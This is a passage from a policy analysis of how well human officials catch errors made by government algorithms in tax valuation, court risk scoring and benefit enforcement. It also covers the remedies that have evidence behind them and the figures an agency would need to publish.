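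This is some of the best evidence that officials can catch a machine's mistakes, because the errors were real and the staff were doing their normal work. However, it comes from one office and is about decisions on whether to open an investigation. Green acknowledges the result but cites other evidence that wrong algorithmic output makes experts' judgements worse.

Two recent experiments with Senegal's tax administration suggest opposite conclusions. In the first, officials valued homes in Dakar for property tax. Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus algorithms*, randomly divided 94 neighbourhoods, containing more than 41,600 properties, into two equal groups. In one group, officials used their own judgement. In the other, an algorithm calculated the value from satellite data and from features that officials recorded on site. The paper also estimates the values an algorithm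 would have produced without any input from officials.

Researchers compared valuations by officials and by two algorithms with professional assessors' valuations of 2,289 properties. On average, the algorithm that used officials' observations came 45% closer to the professional value than the officials' own valuations did, and the algorithm without those observations came 56% closer. The officials made the first algorithm less accurate by entering wrong details about the buildings.

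The officials had particular trouble with expensive homes, which they undervalued. They did the same in a separate test with photographs, where they had nothing to gain by it, so Knebelmann and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to a lack of knowledge rather than collusion with owners. The officials also valued the same photographed house 31% lower when told its owner was retired. More training or experience would not have improved their valuations much, according to the researchers.

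However, officials were less likely than the algorithm to overvalue the cheapest fifth of properties. The algorithm's overall lead was also much smaller when officials had met the owner or when the home was rented, perhaps because they could then ask what the rent was. The researchers suggest leaving the cheapest fifth to officials and the rest to the algorithm without staff input. The comparison may favor the algorithm somewhat, because the researchers calibrated it on valuations by the same kind of professional, although it also did well on properties left out of the calibration.

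In the other Senegalese experiment, tax inspectors selected half of the year's business audits and a risk-scoring formula selected the rest. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) first reported that the audits the formula selected detected 89% less evasion than those the inspectors selected. A revised version put the shortfall at 47%. Inspectors were also 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the formula's selections, so their reluctance may explain part of the difference. The formula was also at a disadvantage because nobody could measure evasion beforehand to calibrate the scores, as the Dakar researchers had done with property values.

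Neither experiment had officials approve or reject a proposed penalty, so the evidence about reviewers is indirect. But the experiments suggest that it matters whether the official has useful information that the computer lacks. Experienced inspectors knew things about businesses that a simple formula left out. The officials in Dakar mostly had less useful information about house prices than the algorithm used, except when they could talk to somebody who lived there.

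Court studies are just as mixed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of algorithms in judicial decisions, reports that judges followed one American pretrial release tool 70% of the time. In another study, some judges outperformed the algorithm. Laboratory participants who received an algorithm's advice predicted more accurately than those without it, but significantly less accurately than the algorithm alone. In a different laboratory study, the advice changed people's predictions in only 7% of cases. The review also cites an analysis of 22 observational studies, more than half of which had a serious risk of bias.

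Benefit offices have less research of this kind. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban concluded in 2025 that research had not settled which oversight techniques suit benefit programmes or what training reviewers need. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) mentions a randomised trial in which a chatbot helped caseworkers answer factual questions when its answers were accurate. In enforcement, the harder question is what caseworkers do when the computer is wrong.

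### Why reviewers miss errors

A reviewer who sees only the system's data is unlikely to find an error in it, as with Michigan's averaged wages. The data can also influence what a reviewer thinks about. In experiments that Green cites, judges, law students and members of the public gave more weight to a defendant's risk, relative to other considerations, after seeing a risk score. An official whose screen shows a $4,800 debt and no information about rent may similarly focus on the debt and forget to ask about hardship.

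According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, earlier studies found that time pressure and complicated tasks may make people rely more on a computer's advice. Even ten minutes on a file may be too short if the employer takes a day to return a call. The official then has to choose between leaving the case open and accepting the figure on the screen.

That choice depends partly on what the official must answer for. A manager can easily count unfinished cases but may never learn of a wrong approval if the person pays without complaint. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite evidence that people show less automation bias when they expect to justify their decisions to others. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's follow-up interviews saw their role as representing their employer and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. A benefit officer with a target for closing cases might feel similarly.

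Giving staff a reason to check beforehand is better than blaming them afterwards. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man based on a bad facial recognition match, the police chief blamed a "horrible investigation" and disciplined the officers involved. Green notes that, by the chief's own account, the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have investigated properly, but they had not chosen to introduce such an unreliable tool.

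Officials may also stop looking if errors are rare. If one flag in 1,000 is wrong, someone who approves everything will be right 99.9% of the time and may go months without a reason to change the habit. Revenue NSW's officials got very little practice at finding problems because their traffic lights were almost always green. Rarity cannot explain what happened in Michigan, where wrong accusations were common. Investigators there also needed a way to learn that their earlier decisions had been wrong.

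Reviewers often get no feedback on how their decisions turned out. Participants told Gaudeul and colleagues that without it they could not judge their own performance or the AI's. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override. In enforcement, an official could learn from appeals, but only about people who appealed.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Giving reviewers an independent record has the clearest support from government experience of any remedy. In HMRC's 2024 pilot, the payroll check removed 527 people before anyone wrote to them, but HMRC then suspended payments to 1,411 families it later found eligible. If all 527 were eligible too, the check caught 527 of 1,938 wrong flags, or about 27%. That is well below the 60% in the invented example, but the check was still worthwhile because it required nothing of the people it cleared.

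After HMRC dropped the check for its wider rollout, 61% of the families whose payments it suspended were eligible, up from 39% in the pilot, although the rollout also differed from the pilot in other ways.

Another remedy, explaining how the algorithm works, has a much poorer record. Studies cited by Green found that explanations did not help people use predictions better and sometimes led them to trust wrong ones more. Showing people a model's workings even made them worse at spotting its mistakes. An official reviewing Dana's case would learn more from one payslip than from a chart of how each factor contributed to her risk score.

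Agencies can also make reviewers write down their reasons. Allegheny County requires a written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides, which Green lists among the practices that researchers still need to evaluate. Staff there did override wrong scores despite the extra work. But requiring reasons only for disagreement makes agreeing easier. A fairer rule would also require a short reason for approvals, naming the evidence the official checked, such as "The employer confirmed her last day by telephone." Officials would find it much harder to write that without doing any work than to tick a box.

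An agency could also ask for the official's own view before showing the computer's answer. Experiments cited by Green suggest that this can improve decisions, but they were not run in government offices. It is also hard to do fully in enforcement, because an official who receives a file from the fraud system already knows that the system found something suspicious. The agency could partly solve this by mixing in files that the system had not flagged. It could also ask the official what Dana earned in each fortnight before revealing that the computer had calculated a debt of $4,800.

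An agency can measure *d* directly by planting known errors. It could put 200 invented wrong cases among the real ones and count how many the officials stop. If they stop 120, the catch rate is 60%, give or take about 7 percentage points. The officials would also see errors more often and could quickly find out which ones they had missed. The test cases have to resemble real ones and stay out of the payment system so that no bank receives an order about an invented person. They won't show how officials handle a type of error that nobody at the agency has thought of.

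An agency can find those unexpected errors by having a second official investigate a random sample of real cases in depth, without knowing what the first official decided. In the invented example, suppose the second official re-examines 400 of the 8,400 approved cases and finds 38 wrong, or 9.5%. At that rate, about 800 of the approvals were wrong, though the true number is probably between about 560 and 1,040. The agency also needs to sample the 1,600 cases that officials stopped. If three-quarters of those were wrongly flagged, officials caught about 1,200 errors and missed about 800, a catch rate of 60%.

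The second official must be free to question the rules as well as the case file. Quality checks on Australia's job seeker penalties missed the unlawful cancellations because they tested the software against the department's instructions, which were mistaken.

In a policy brief for the German economic research institute ZEW, Walter (2023) proposed testing human oversight and not relying on it if it fails to prevent harm or makes matters worse. An agency could do this before a system goes live by having officials review a few hundred cases whose correct outcomes it already knows. The agency would learn how much protection the officials add. It might also find that they stop so many valid cases that it would do better to improve the data first.

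### What would an outsider need to see?

To judge an agency's reviewers, an outsider needs enough figures to fill in the table at the start of this section. The agency would have to publish:

- the number of people the system flagged, and the number whose cases officials stopped before the agency acted;
- the results of independent random samples of both the approved and the stopped cases;
- the method behind those samples, including who checked them and what evidence they could obtain;
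- the typical time officials spent on a case, and the records they could open.

It should also break the results down by group where the numbers are large enough. Green reports that judges often made harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same risk score. A reviewer with that habit could catch a respectable share of errors overall while protecting one group much better than another.

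The American food aid programme SNAP comes close to independent sampling. States regularly investigate random samples of cases, and federal staff recheck some of them. Because the samples are random, they include households that never complained. The U.S. Department of Agriculture, which oversees the programme, publishes payment error rates and the underlying quality control data. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation study, lists both among its sources.

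But a payment error rate measures how the whole programme performs, so a state with accurate software and careless reviewers could have the same rate as one with poor software and excellent reviewers. To separate the software's errors from the reviewers', a state would also have to record what the computer proposed in each sampled case and what the official changed.

HMRC's pilot provides more of the figures needed to judge a single check, because the National Audit Office reported both how many people the payroll check removed and how many eligible families it missed. The missing figure is how many of the 527 had moved abroad while staying on a British payroll. HMRC could estimate that by investigating a random sample of people who pass the check, while continuing to pay their child benefit.
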